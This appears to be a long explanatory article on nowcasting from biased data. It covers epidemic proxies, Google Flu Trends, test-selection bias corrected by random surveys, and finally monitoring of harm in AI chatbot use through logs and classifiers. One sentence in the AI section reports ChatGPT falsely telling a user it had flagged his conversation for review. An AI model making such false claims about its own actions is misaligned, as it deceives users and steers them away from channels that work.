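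Where past states never become known, an analyst can instead assume a model of how the disease spreads, though the estimates then depend on that model. Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements*, simulate many possible epidemics and favour those that fit the incoming data. When a late report arrives, their method simulates the last few days again. In tests on simulated outbreaks, this gave more accurate estimates and fewer false alarms than a standard filter, which cannot revise its past estimates.

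### Testing with the data of the day

A method for combining signals is easy to overrate in hindsight, because the data now in a database are cleaner than those an analyst had at the time. A fair test uses the data as they stood then. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) describes a public database that can return its figures "as of" any past date.

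In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran the same forecasts on as-of data and on final data. The final data made performance look up to 10% better. The choice of data also changed which signals seemed useful. Two measures of COVID-like illness from insurance claims did about equally well on final data, but one was clearly better on as-of data because its early values needed less revision.

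Jahja and colleagues used as-of data for nearly everything in their COVID-19 study. On each of 243 days from October 2020 to June 2021, they made estimates for each of the previous ten days in the 50 states and the 200 largest counties. The main exception was the search data. Google often published it more than a week late, but the researchers treated it as available after one day because they considered the delay avoidable. They used insurance claims only after four days, because insurers revise them heavily at first.

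The results depended on how far back the target day was:

- **One day back:** only fusion gives an estimate, since deconvolution needs at least two days.
- **Two to six days back:** every individual proxy beats deconvolution alone, and the plain average of the estimates beats them all.
- **Seven days back:** deconvolution is about as accurate as the average.
- **Eight to ten days back:** deconvolution is better.

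These comparisons exclude the search data and include insurance claims only from the fourth day back. After a week, enough case reports have arrived that the proxies are no longer needed. In the detailed comparisons, the plain average was rarely the most accurate method for any single estimate, but it was never the least accurate. That consistency may matter more than a slightly lower average error to an official who has to act on one number.

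The extra day is less certain than the gain in accuracy because it depends on having survey results within a day, and McDonald and colleagues, who used the same survey, put its lag at two days. The real-time estimates and the later ones used to judge them came from the same case reports, so both could be wrong in the same way.

### Where proxies help most

McDonald and colleagues tested whether proxies improve forecasts of case rates one to three weeks ahead. They compared forecasts from past cases alone with forecasts that also used one of the same five proxies, in 306 American hospital regions during the second half of 2020. The best forecasts had an error about 20% lower than assuming that the current rate would continue, but the proxies accounted for only part of that reduction. The improvement from the proxies was real, since it disappeared when McDonald and colleagues replaced them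 with random noise.

The proxies helped most when cases were flat or falling, rather than at the start of a wave, when a fast signal might be expected to be most valuable. When cases were rising, forecasts using insurance claims were often worse than forecasts from past cases alone, and only the search data improved on those forecasts on average. McDonald and colleagues found that the proxies ran ahead of cases more clearly when cases were falling than when they were rising.

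A method built to detect upswings did better. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, used 12 data streams from January 2021 to June 2022. They estimated each stream's recent growth rate and how unusual it was, then pooled the evidence across streams. They measured what share of 488 known upswings the method detected at a false alarm rate of 5%.

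| Type of stream | Examples | Upswings detected by a single stream | Average gain from combining streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Hospital admissions, reported cases | 80–95% | 2% |
| Medium | Doctor visits, searches for loss of smell | 30–50% | 21% |
| Weak | Reported symptoms, searches for breathing problems | Mostly under 20% | 50% |

The detection rates are for three weeks of data. The gains are relative to the best single stream of each type and are averaged over different lengths of data. Weak streams gained most because they had the most noise to average out. Similarly, McDonald and colleagues found that proxies helped less clearly in whole states, where case counts are steadier, than in hospital regions.

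The figures for the strong streams are partly circular, because Lyu and colleagues identified the upswings from later, smoothed versions of three streams and then tested how well the same three streams detected them. They repeated the test with upswings identified from hospital admissions alone and found a similar ranking. They acknowledge that a flu wave can raise searches for COVID-19 symptoms. Such a wave would distort several streams at once, so combining them would not help.

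### When severity drifts

So far we have used the outcome count as a fixed standard for the proxies, but its relation to infections can also change. Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution*, cite global estimates that death followed 3.6% of recorded cases of the original COVID-19 strain, 2.0% for Delta and 0.7% for Omicron. Suppose 100,000 people catch Omicron and 700 die. An analyst who still uses Delta's rate divides 700 by 0.02 and estimates 35,000 cases.

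Updating the rate is also difficult because deaths lag admissions. The common approach divides recent deaths by recent cases or admissions. Suppose weekly admissions fall from 1,000 to 500, and 20% of patients die a week after admission. In the second week, 200 people die and 500 enter hospital, so the ratio is 40%, twice the true rate. Comparing deaths with the previous week's admissions would fix this example, but in reality some patients die within days and others after a month, so a single lag removes only part of the bias.

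Goldwasser and colleagues instead adapted deconvolution to let the death rate vary over time. For hospital patients in Pennsylvania, their method estimated a rate of about 30% in the winter wave of early 2021. The estimate fell below 15% as the wave ended, rose again with Delta, and reached a low of around 10% after the first Omicron wave. Ratios calculated in real time reached 40% that first winter, and in April 2022 they rose while the Omicron wave was receding. No one knows the true rates, so they also tested their method on deaths simulated from known rates. In hindsight estimates, its error was 55% lower than that of the usual lagged ratio.

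This works because Pennsylvania counted both admissions and deaths. An analyst who has only deaths can't tell fewer infections from a milder virus. Adding a fast proxy may not settle the matter, because searches that stay high while deaths fall could reflect a milder virus or people searching more because a new variant is in the news.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known failure of a fast proxy, and news coverage is one of the usual explanations. It used searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the CDC publishes about a week late and then revises. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates, some queries were likely to match by chance or because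 they were popular in winter.

*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts that the model missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009. In the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated flu and put the peak three weeks late. Google recalibrated the model after each failure. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the September 2009 version used data from the start of the pandemic. A good fit to the first wave therefore would not have shown that this version could have detected the wave at the time.

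*Social media* gives two explanations for the overestimates: news about flu prompted healthy people to search, and the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. The first is plausible because *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* later found that flu searches peaked alongside searches and news about COVID-19, with no matching peak in flu-like illness. Neither explanation easily accounts for the 2009 miss. That wave came in spring, outside the usual season, and a model trained on ordinary winters was unlikely to estimate it well.

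Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested whether regular recalibration would have prevented the failures. Every week, they refitted a correction that combined Google's estimates with the CDC figures for the previous three weeks, as they stood at the time. The table gives the mean squared error against the CDC's final figures, for the country and its ten health regions.

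| Flu season | CDC's first figure, a week later | Google Flu Trends | With weekly correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 2011/12 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 2012/13 | 0.18 | 5.75 | 0.62 |
| 2013/14 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 2014/15 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

According to this table, the correction removed 89% of the squared error in 2012/13; the abstract gives 80%. Squaring exaggerates large errors, so the size of a typical miss is easier to interpret. It fell from about 2.4 percentage points of doctor visits to 0.8. Regular recalibration would thus have greatly improved the estimates, but 2012/13 would still have been a bad season, with more than twice the error of any other. A correction that relies on last week's official figures can't respond to a burst of news coverage until those figures arrive.

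Kandula and Shaman also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures. In the table this holds only for 2011/12. They base the conclusion instead on the errors of one-week-ahead estimates, where the official data do worse. The corrected estimates were probably better than extrapolating from last week's official figure, but not better than waiting a week for the new one.

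Google's search-based flu estimates are still useful when combined with official counts. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that a constantly refitted model made errors 16 to 53% smaller when it used Google's estimates along with past flu levels than when it used past flu levels alone. Google's mistake was to publish the search-based estimate on its own and recalibrate it only occasionally, although it could have used the official figures to correct the estimate every week.

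### Blind spots inherited from the outcome count

Recalibration is only as good as the count it relies on. Google Flu Trends was trained to predict doctor visits for fever with a cough or sore throat, but many people with those symptoms do not have influenza. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, therefore compared it with laboratory tests for the virus as well as with doctor visits. The official figures also omit people with influenza who stay at home. Google Flu Trends would have reproduced both errors even if it had predicted doctor visits perfectly.

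This is true of fusion in general. If only a share $\pi$ of infections enters the outcome count, a regression fitted to that count will predict $\pi x$ instead of $x$. Jahja and colleagues accepted this from the start, writing that their target "simply inherits any confounding" in the case reports.

Frequent recalibration can even remove a correct warning. In the earlier example, infections double while the share that tests detect halves, so confirmed cases stay at 400. If searches follow infections perfectly, the search index rises from 100 to 200.

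| | Infections | Search index | Estimate from searches | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| After the rise, old regression | 2,000 | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| After the rise, new regression | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 400 |

At first the estimate correctly doubles. Then the confirmed cases come in at 400, and the analyst concludes that the search data overstated infections. She refits the regression, and from then on her nowcast matches the confirmed cases perfectly but misses the doubling of infections. In her data this looks just like the winter of 2012–13, when searches rose far more than doctor visits. She can't tell from the two series whether healthy people are searching more or sick people are testing less.

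A fused estimate can still be right about the direction of an epidemic. Jahja and colleagues point out that the growth rate depends on the ratio of one day's infections to the previous day's, so $\pi$ cancels out if it is the same on both days. A count that consistently misses 60% of infections will therefore give the right growth rate. Getting the level right as well requires dividing by $\pi$, which must come from outside the fused signals, for instance from a survey that tests people at random.

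For AI harms, both the level and the direction are in doubt, because $\pi$ may change quickly with press interest or a new reporting law. The counts are also often too small to calibrate anything. Jahja and colleagues fitted each line to about 45 daily values, whereas the press-based record of autonomous vehicle incidents grows by about 0.6 incidents a month. A company with plenty of usage data and automated flags could still train its nowcast to predict the incidents that appear in the news. If, as in the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 deepfake frauds never make the news, the nowcast would settle at around 100, however many signals the company added.

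## Ascertainment bias and the random survey that corrects it

During the pandemic, two large surveys in England tested people at random, whether or not they felt ill. These surveys made it possible to estimate $\pi$, the share of infections that enter the data. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) used one of them to correct the ordinary test results of more than 300 local authorities.

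### The odds of taking a test

England's ordinary PCR tests went mainly to people with symptoms, contacts of known cases, and health and care workers. Infected people were therefore much more likely than others to take one. Nicholson and colleagues describe this bias with a single number:

$$\delta = \log\frac{\text{odds}(\text{tested}\mid\text{infected})}{\text{odds}(\text{tested}\mid\text{not infected})}$$

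The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. If infected and uninfected people are equally likely to take a test, $\delta$ is zero. At $\delta = 3$, the odds of taking a test are about 20 times ($e^3$) as high for infected people as for uninfected people.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 are infected and the test makes no errors. An infected person has a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) of taking a test this week, which gives 200 positive results. With $\delta = 3$, an uninfected person's odds of taking a test are 0.25 / 20, or about 0.012, which is a chance of 1.2%. Of the 99,000 uninfected people, 1,217 therefore test negative.

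Only 1% of the town is infected, but 200 of the 1,417 tests are positive, so an analyst who divides positives by tests gets about 14%, which is 14 times too high. Dividing the same 200 positives by the number of residents gives 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure.

Both errors were large in practice. *Why COVID-19 test data is skewed*, a blog post about the researchers' work, reports that the share of positive tests was often ten times the true prevalence. Case counts missed fewer infections than in the example. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* pools nine comparisons with English survey data from autumn 2020 and concludes that notified cases included about 39% of infections.

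### A fall in cases with no change in the epidemic

Suppose infected people in the town start to rely on home tests, so fewer of them take a PCR test and $\delta$ drops to 2. Everyone else tests as before. An infected person's chance of taking a PCR test falls from 20% to 8.4%, and positive results fall from 200 to 84. Officials would see cases drop by 58% in a week, even though the number of infections stayed the same.

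The table sets this beside another change, in which the odds of taking a test double for everyone.

| | At first | Odds of testing double for everyone | Fewer infected people test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True infections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $\delta$ | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Positive tests | 200 | 333 | 84 |
| Negative tests | 1,217 | 2,405 | 1,217 |
| Share of tests positive | 14.1% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Infections estimated with $\delta = 3$ | 1,008 | 1,007 | 425 |

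When testing expands, cases rise by two-thirds and the share of positive tests falls slightly, so the two usual statistics suggest opposite trends in infections. The estimate in the last row hardly changes because it uses the negative tests to account for the amount of testing.

To calculate it, let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative tests and $M$ the population. When few people are infected, $n_-/M$ is close to the chance that an uninfected person takes a test. In the first column it is 1.22%, against a true 1.23%. Let $\hat\nu$ be the logarithm of the corresponding odds. Then

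$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\nu+\delta)}}, \qquad \hat I = \frac{n_+}{\pi}$$

In the first column, $\pi$ is 19.8%, and 200 / 0.198 is 1,008. This simplifies the calculation by Nicholson and colleagues, who compute a full probability distribution for the number of infections. They can also allow for false test results and for people who still test positive after they stop being infectious.

The correction handles changes in the volume of testing but fails when $\delta$ changes unnoticed, as in the last column. An analyst cannot detect such a change from the tests alone. For example, an analyst would expect 200 positive and 1,217 negative tests from 1,000 infections at $\delta = 3$, but also from 2,400 infections at $\delta = 2$.

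### Two random surveys

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its COVID-19 Infection Survey in April 2020. It chose private households at random and tested their members repeatedly. By the end of March 2022, it had collected more than 8.4 million swabs, according to ONS figures. The other survey, REACT, led by Imperial College London, drew a new sample for each round from the National Health Service's list of patients. People aged five and over who agreed to take part received a swab by post. *Twin peaks* (Elliott, Eales and colleagues, 2022) lists 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022, with roughly 95,000 to 175,000 swabs in each.

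Because the organisers chose whom to invite, the results did not depend on who sought a test or on whether tests were available. The survey also included people who felt well. In the last round, 2.6% of participants without symptoms tested positive, and few of them would have had a reason to get an ordinary test.

However, a random survey is imprecise for small areas. In the three rounds between November 2020 and February 2021, REACT had between 248 and 2,387 swabs from each local authority. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 swabs would produce five positives on average, but could easily produce two or eight by chance. The ordinary programme had between 1,117 and 42,458 tests in the same areas, so its results were far more precise, but they were badly biased.

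### From a region to a town

Nicholson and colleagues used the survey to measure the bias over a large area and then applied the result to small ones:

1. Estimate prevalence in each of England's nine regions from REACT alone.
2. Compare it with the ordinary tests in the same region and week to find $\delta$.
3. Let $\delta$ vary smoothly over time, so that weeks without a survey borrow from the weeks around them.
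4. Apply the region's $\delta$ to the ordinary tests in each local authority.

Suppose a region has a million people and 50 of 5,000 random swabs are positive. Prevalence is then 1%, which implies 10,000 infections. If ordinary testing in the same week finds 2,000 positives and 12,170 negatives, it has reached a fifth of the infected people, and $\delta$ is 3.0.

In one town of 100,000 people in this region, ordinary testing finds 400 positives and 1,600 negatives, a raw positive share of 20%. With $\delta = 3$, the formula gives about 1,600 infections, or 1.6% of the town.

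The survey alone would give a much less precise estimate for this town. It would have about 500 swabs there and eight positives, which is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from 0.7% to 3.1%. The corrected estimate is uncertain too, mainly because the regional prevalence is itself estimated from 50 positives. If the true regional figure is between 0.7% and 1.3%, the town's is between about 1.2% and 2.1%. Most of the remaining error is shared by all the towns in the region, so an official can compare them with more confidence than that range suggests.

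The first step deliberately leaves out the ordinary tests. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (2021), a companion paper, notes that in one week ordinary tests outnumbered REACT's swabs 87 to 1. If a model estimated prevalence and $\delta$ together from all the data, even a small mistake in how it represented ordinary testing could outweigh the survey data. The researchers therefore use only the survey to determine regional prevalence when they estimate $\delta$.

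### Checking the corrected estimates

To validate the method, Nicholson and colleagues compared their corrected local estimates with REACT's local results. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. A negative number means that the corrected estimates were too low. The national prevalence figures come from Elliott and colleagues.

| REACT round | National prevalence | Average bias (points) | Bias relative to prevalence |
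|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (November–December 2020) | 0.94% | –0.08 | –9% |
| 8 (January 2021) | 1.57% | –0.07 | –4% |
| 9 (February 2021) | 0.49% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 10 (March 2021) | 0.20% | 0.03 | 15% |
| 11 (April–May 2021) | 0.10% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 8, with its survey data left out | 1.57% | 0.05 | 3% |

This is a very large improvement on the raw positive shares, which were often ten times too high. The 0.03-point error in March 2021 is less impressive as a relative error of 15%, but prevalence was then so low that the survey's own uncertainty was about as large.

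The first five rows are a weaker test than they may appear. The method learned $\delta$ from REACT's regional results for the middle week of each round, and the researchers then checked it against local results for the whole round, so many of the same swabs were used for both. Since the correction forces the regional level to match REACT, a small average bias is almost guaranteed. The comparison is a better test of whether one $\delta$ works for all the towns in a region.

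The last row shows a harder test, in which the researchers left out the January 2021 round and inferred $\delta$ for that month from the other rounds. The estimates were less precise but still came within 0.05 points on average, even though the Alpha variant was driving infections to a peak that month. In another test, a single $\delta$ for the whole country also gave accurate local estimates.

They also checked whether the corrected data could predict where cases would rise. They used the data to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infectious person infects, in every local authority. The rank correlation between this estimate and the change in cases over the next week was 0.73 where weekly cases exceeded 500 per 100,000, but only 0.29 where they were at or below 200. This supports the estimates of whether infections were rising or falling, at least in badly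 affected areas. It does little to confirm the estimated level of infection, because the later case counts came from the same biased testing.

### When $\delta$ moves

The method assumes that $\delta$ changes slowly and is similar across a region. Both assumptions held reasonably well in the winter of 2020–21. Before September 2020 and after March 2021, $\delta$ may have differed more between regions, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this.

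Over a longer period, the relation between tests and infections shifted. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* compares daily cases with REACT's results over 23 months. Cases trailed the survey by three days until December 2020, ran seven days ahead of it in the first half of 2021, and trailed it by one day from September 2021. The two series agreed least in this last period.

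Testing rules also changed abruptly. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* reports that, from early 2022, people with a positive home test no longer needed a confirmatory PCR test. From 31 January the official figures also counted reinfections. The data that Nicholson and colleagues used ended in June 2021, before these changes. If $\delta$ drops within a week and the next survey is a month away, a smooth curve will spread the drop over several weeks, and the estimates will be too low in the meantime. With the drop from 3 to 2 in the example, the estimates could be 58% too low at first. The method would be of little use where $\delta$ jumps all the time, as it may for AI incident reports that depend on press interest.

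### Surveys with 250,000 answers a week

A very large survey can still be badly biased. In the spring of 2021, three American surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the surveys with official records, which gave the true number fairly accurately. The largest survey was the Facebook survey that Jahja and colleagues used as a proxy for infections. It invited a random sample of Facebook users every day, but only a small percentage answered.

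| Survey | Responses per week | Error (percentage points) | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 | 8 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 | 12 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 | about 140 |

The last column gives the *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would typically have the same error. The figures are rough and assume a true uptake of 60%. A random sample of $n$ people is typically off by $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, which equals 17 points when $n$ is about 8. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the Facebook survey's effective size below 10. A conventional margin of error for 250,000 answers would be about 0.2 points, so readers who relied on it would have been almost certain of a wrong number.

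They explain the error with an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated, $f$ is the share of the population that answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of vaccination status in the population. With 250,000 answers from 250 million adults, $f$ is 0.1% and the square root is 31.6. At 60% uptake, $\sigma$ is 0.49, so a correlation of only 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. A correlation that small would be nearly impossible to notice without the official records.

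We can express the same error as a $\delta$. If 60% of adults have had the vaccine but 77% of respondents report having had it, vaccinated people's odds of answering are about 2.2 times those of others, and $\delta$ is 0.8. This $\delta$ is far below the 3 in the testing example, but the error is larger in percentage points because vaccination was common and infection was rare.

A large sample did not prevent a large error in India either. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses, overestimated uptake there by 37 percentage points on average. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points. That is still a large error, so careful design alone does not make a small survey accurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of vaccination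 in Germany and found a median error of 9.8 points.

### The reply from the survey's operators

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination. They object to judging it by that alone, because they built it to detect local changes in symptoms, and a roughly constant bias does little to hinder that.

They illustrate the point with a population split into two equal groups. People in the first group are twice as likely to be vaccinated as those in the second, and four times as likely to answer a survey. Under these assumptions, the survey estimate is always 1.2 times the true uptake.

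| | Early in the campaign | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True uptake | 15% | 60% |
| Survey estimate | 18% | 72% |
| Error | 3 points | 12 points |
| $\delta$ | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The error quadruples even though nobody's willingness to answer has changed. The survey still correctly shows that uptake has quadrupled. Reinhart and Tibshirani use this example to argue that a rising $\rho$ does not prove that a survey is getting worse.

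The example also shows a problem with the correction method, because $\delta$ more than doubles too. Similarly, $\delta$ for infections could change if the virus spread from students who rarely take tests to nurses who take them every week. An analyst who watches only for new testing rules would miss this change.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also estimated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. It would have needed more than 70,000 people early in the vaccination campaign, nearly 4,000 on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The effective sample size of 8 therefore applies only to estimates of national uptake, and the same data were still quite useful for ranking states.

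Their reply is convincing for trends and rankings, but it doesn't help an official who has to act when the rate reaches a set level. Under the German rules of November 2021, a reported rate that was always half the true rate would have shown the trend correctly but triggered the restrictions much too late.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also speculate that some respondents may have felt uncomfortable admitting that they had not had the vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated and included "Yes, I have received the vaccine" among the answers, which may have made it easier to be honest. If they are right, part of the 17 points came from false answers rather than from who answered, and random selection would not fix that part.

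### Cost, delay and refusal

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone can afford a survey like England's. The COVID-19 Infection Survey cost £988.5 million in total, according to the ONS's reply to a freedom-of-information request (*FOI Ref: FOI-2023-1334*). *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) reports that only two American states, Indiana and Ohio, had carried out statewide random testing by June 2021. Irons and Raftery (2021) used those two surveys to anchor a model of deaths, cases and tests in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*. They describe such surveys as sparse in time and space, with results that come "with a big delay". Even in Britain, the ONS estimates of new infections appeared a couple of weeks late, according to *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United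 Kingdom*.

Many people also refuse to take part. *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025) reports that REACT sent 14 million invitations and that 17.9% of them led to a valid swab. The rate was 30.5% in the first round, during lockdown, and had fallen to 11.7% by the summer of 2021. Participants were more likely to be vaccinated than the population, so the researchers think REACT probably underestimated prevalence. Weighting by characteristics such as age and region corrects this only if the people who respond are typical of their group.

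Suppose 18% of uninfected people return a swab but only 14% of infected people do. A true prevalence of 1% would then appear as 0.78%, and every local estimate that relies on the survey would be about a fifth too low. The validation could not have revealed this error, because it used REACT as the standard. The error is still small compared with the one in ordinary testing, where the raw positive share in the example was 14 times too high.

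Paying people to respond reduces the problem. In a randomised experiment, Atchison and colleagues offered vouchers for a returned swab. Among people aged 18 to 22, the response rate was 3.4% with no voucher, 8.1% with £10, 11.9% with £20 and 18.2% with £30. Of those who responded without a voucher, 84% had received a vaccine, compared with about 75% of those who responded when offered £20 or £30 and just over three-quarters of that age group nationally. REACT later offered vouchers to the groups that responded least. The first round with these vouchers received about 7,000 fewer swabs than the round before, but its effective sample size was more than 10,000 larger.

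The survey's delay and much of its cost matter less if it is used only to estimate $\delta$. It can then be infrequent and cover large areas, while ordinary tests supply the weekly and local detail. An old survey remains useful as long as $\delta$ holds steady, as the check that left out the January 2021 round suggests. Spending the money on more ordinary tests instead would add little information while the selection bias remains.

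The rarer the infection, the larger the survey must be. The typical relative error in its estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of positives. With 5,000 swabs and a prevalence of 1%, there are 50 positives and the error is about 14%. At 0.1% there are five positives and the error is 45%. This is probably why the English data gave the clearest estimates of $\delta$ between October 2020 and February 2021, when infections were common. In the spring of 2021, a REACT round of 127,408 swabs found only 115 positives, or about 13 per region.

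Neither of the tests with limited data used a very small survey. One left out a round but kept the others whole, and the other combined regions without removing any swabs. The case for a small calibration survey therefore rests more on this arithmetic than on the validation. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a survey of 5,000 people would probably find no cases, and a random audit of as many AI conversations would probably miss a harm that rare.

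## Fast signals from AI use and the classifiers that read them

A company that runs a chatbot already holds all the conversations that a random audit would sample, and it can count them within hours. But most of what it knows about harm comes from classifiers, software that labels conversations automatically. When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones, and slightly misjudging its error rate can halve the estimated rate of harm.

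### What a provider can see

| Signal | Who can see it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The company behind the app, and usually the one that hosts the model | Conversations it has agreed not to keep |
| Usage summaries | The provider, and the public if it publishes them | Individual cases |
| Automated flags | The provider | Harms that the classifier misses |
| Refusals | The provider and the user | Harmful requests that the model answered |
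| Complaints | The provider | Users who notice nothing or don't write |
| Agent action logs | The provider, and the customer who runs the agent | Effects outside the connected software |

Refusal counts are easy to misread. If users make 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses 900, it answers 100. If the next version refuses 950 of the same 1,000, refusals go up but the number it answers falls to 50.

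User complaints miss some problems. Futurism describes a case in which ChatGPT told a user that it had flagged his conversation for review, although it has no ability to do so. A user who believes this has little reason to complain through a channel that works. Other users never notice a problem. When OpenAI had AI judges look for misbehaviour across millions of conversations, some of what they found appeared to be imperceptible to the users.

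Agents carry out tasks such as editing files or scheduling meetings and leave a log of their actions, but few people have time to read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

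No single company sees all of this data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces it through the supply chain. The company behind an app receives its users' messages. The company that hosts the model also processes them, though its customers often expect it not to look at them. Some business customers' contracts require the provider to keep no conversations. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on private hardware, where neither the developer nor a hosting company sees the conversations.

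### What providers publish

Anthropic's Economic Index is among the most detailed public accounts of AI use. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked its model Claude questions about anonymised transcripts and published only the totals. The March edition covered one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The conversations came from the Claude app and Anthropic's own developer interface, which PPC Land distinguishes from Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

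Anthropic (2026) drew that sample from 5 to 12 February and published the results on 24 March, 40 days after sampling ended. By the June edition, Anthropic (2026) was sampling often enough to see hourly patterns. The public therefore learns about AI use weeks late, mainly because analysing and publishing the data takes so long.

Outside researchers have little data on AI use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that usage data are "concentrated in a handful of labs" and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot, three research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data and returned aggregate results. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* puts each group's sample at about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Another Anthropic study, of how scientists use Claude, covered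 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

OpenAI's Signals series covers only individual plans and so omits business accounts (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from this series that practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1% of the total, and that help with code accounts for only 4.6%. Such series measure exposure and contain almost nothing about harm, but a change in the mix of requests can distort a measure of harm, as the arithmetic below will show.

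### OpenAI's 0.15%

Probably the best-known estimate of distress among chatbot users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Platformer calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million by February 2026, so the same share would mean at least 1.35 million people.

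OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of what counts as a sign of risk, reviewed them with outside mental health experts, and estimated how often such signs occur in real traffic. It calls this an initial analysis and warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. In a footnote, it adds that it has to accept some false positives for its detection system to catch a useful share of the real cases. The post gives no sample size, margin of error or classifier error rates. It also doesn't explain whether 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged or an estimate corrected for the system's mistakes.

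OpenAI also estimates in the post that 0.05% of messages contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent". If the 0.15% of users wrote all of these and sent as many messages as the average user, a third of their messages that week would contain such an indicator, which seems high. More likely, many of the messages contain only implicit signs and come from users outside the 0.15%, or people in distress write far more than others. The two figures measure different hidden states, and neither is the number of harmful responses.

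OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate. Its February 2026 update doesn't include one, and neither does *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which it published in May. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots in distress, still cited 0.15% in November 2026.

The May post explains why a new figure might differ. Some risks appear only across separate conversations that each look harmless alone, and OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs. If OpenAI's measuring system used the same notes, it would find more cases, and the estimate would rise even if users had not changed. OpenAI had already warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

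### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can miss harmful conversations or flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless ones that it flags. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% will on average flag 900 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones.

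| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

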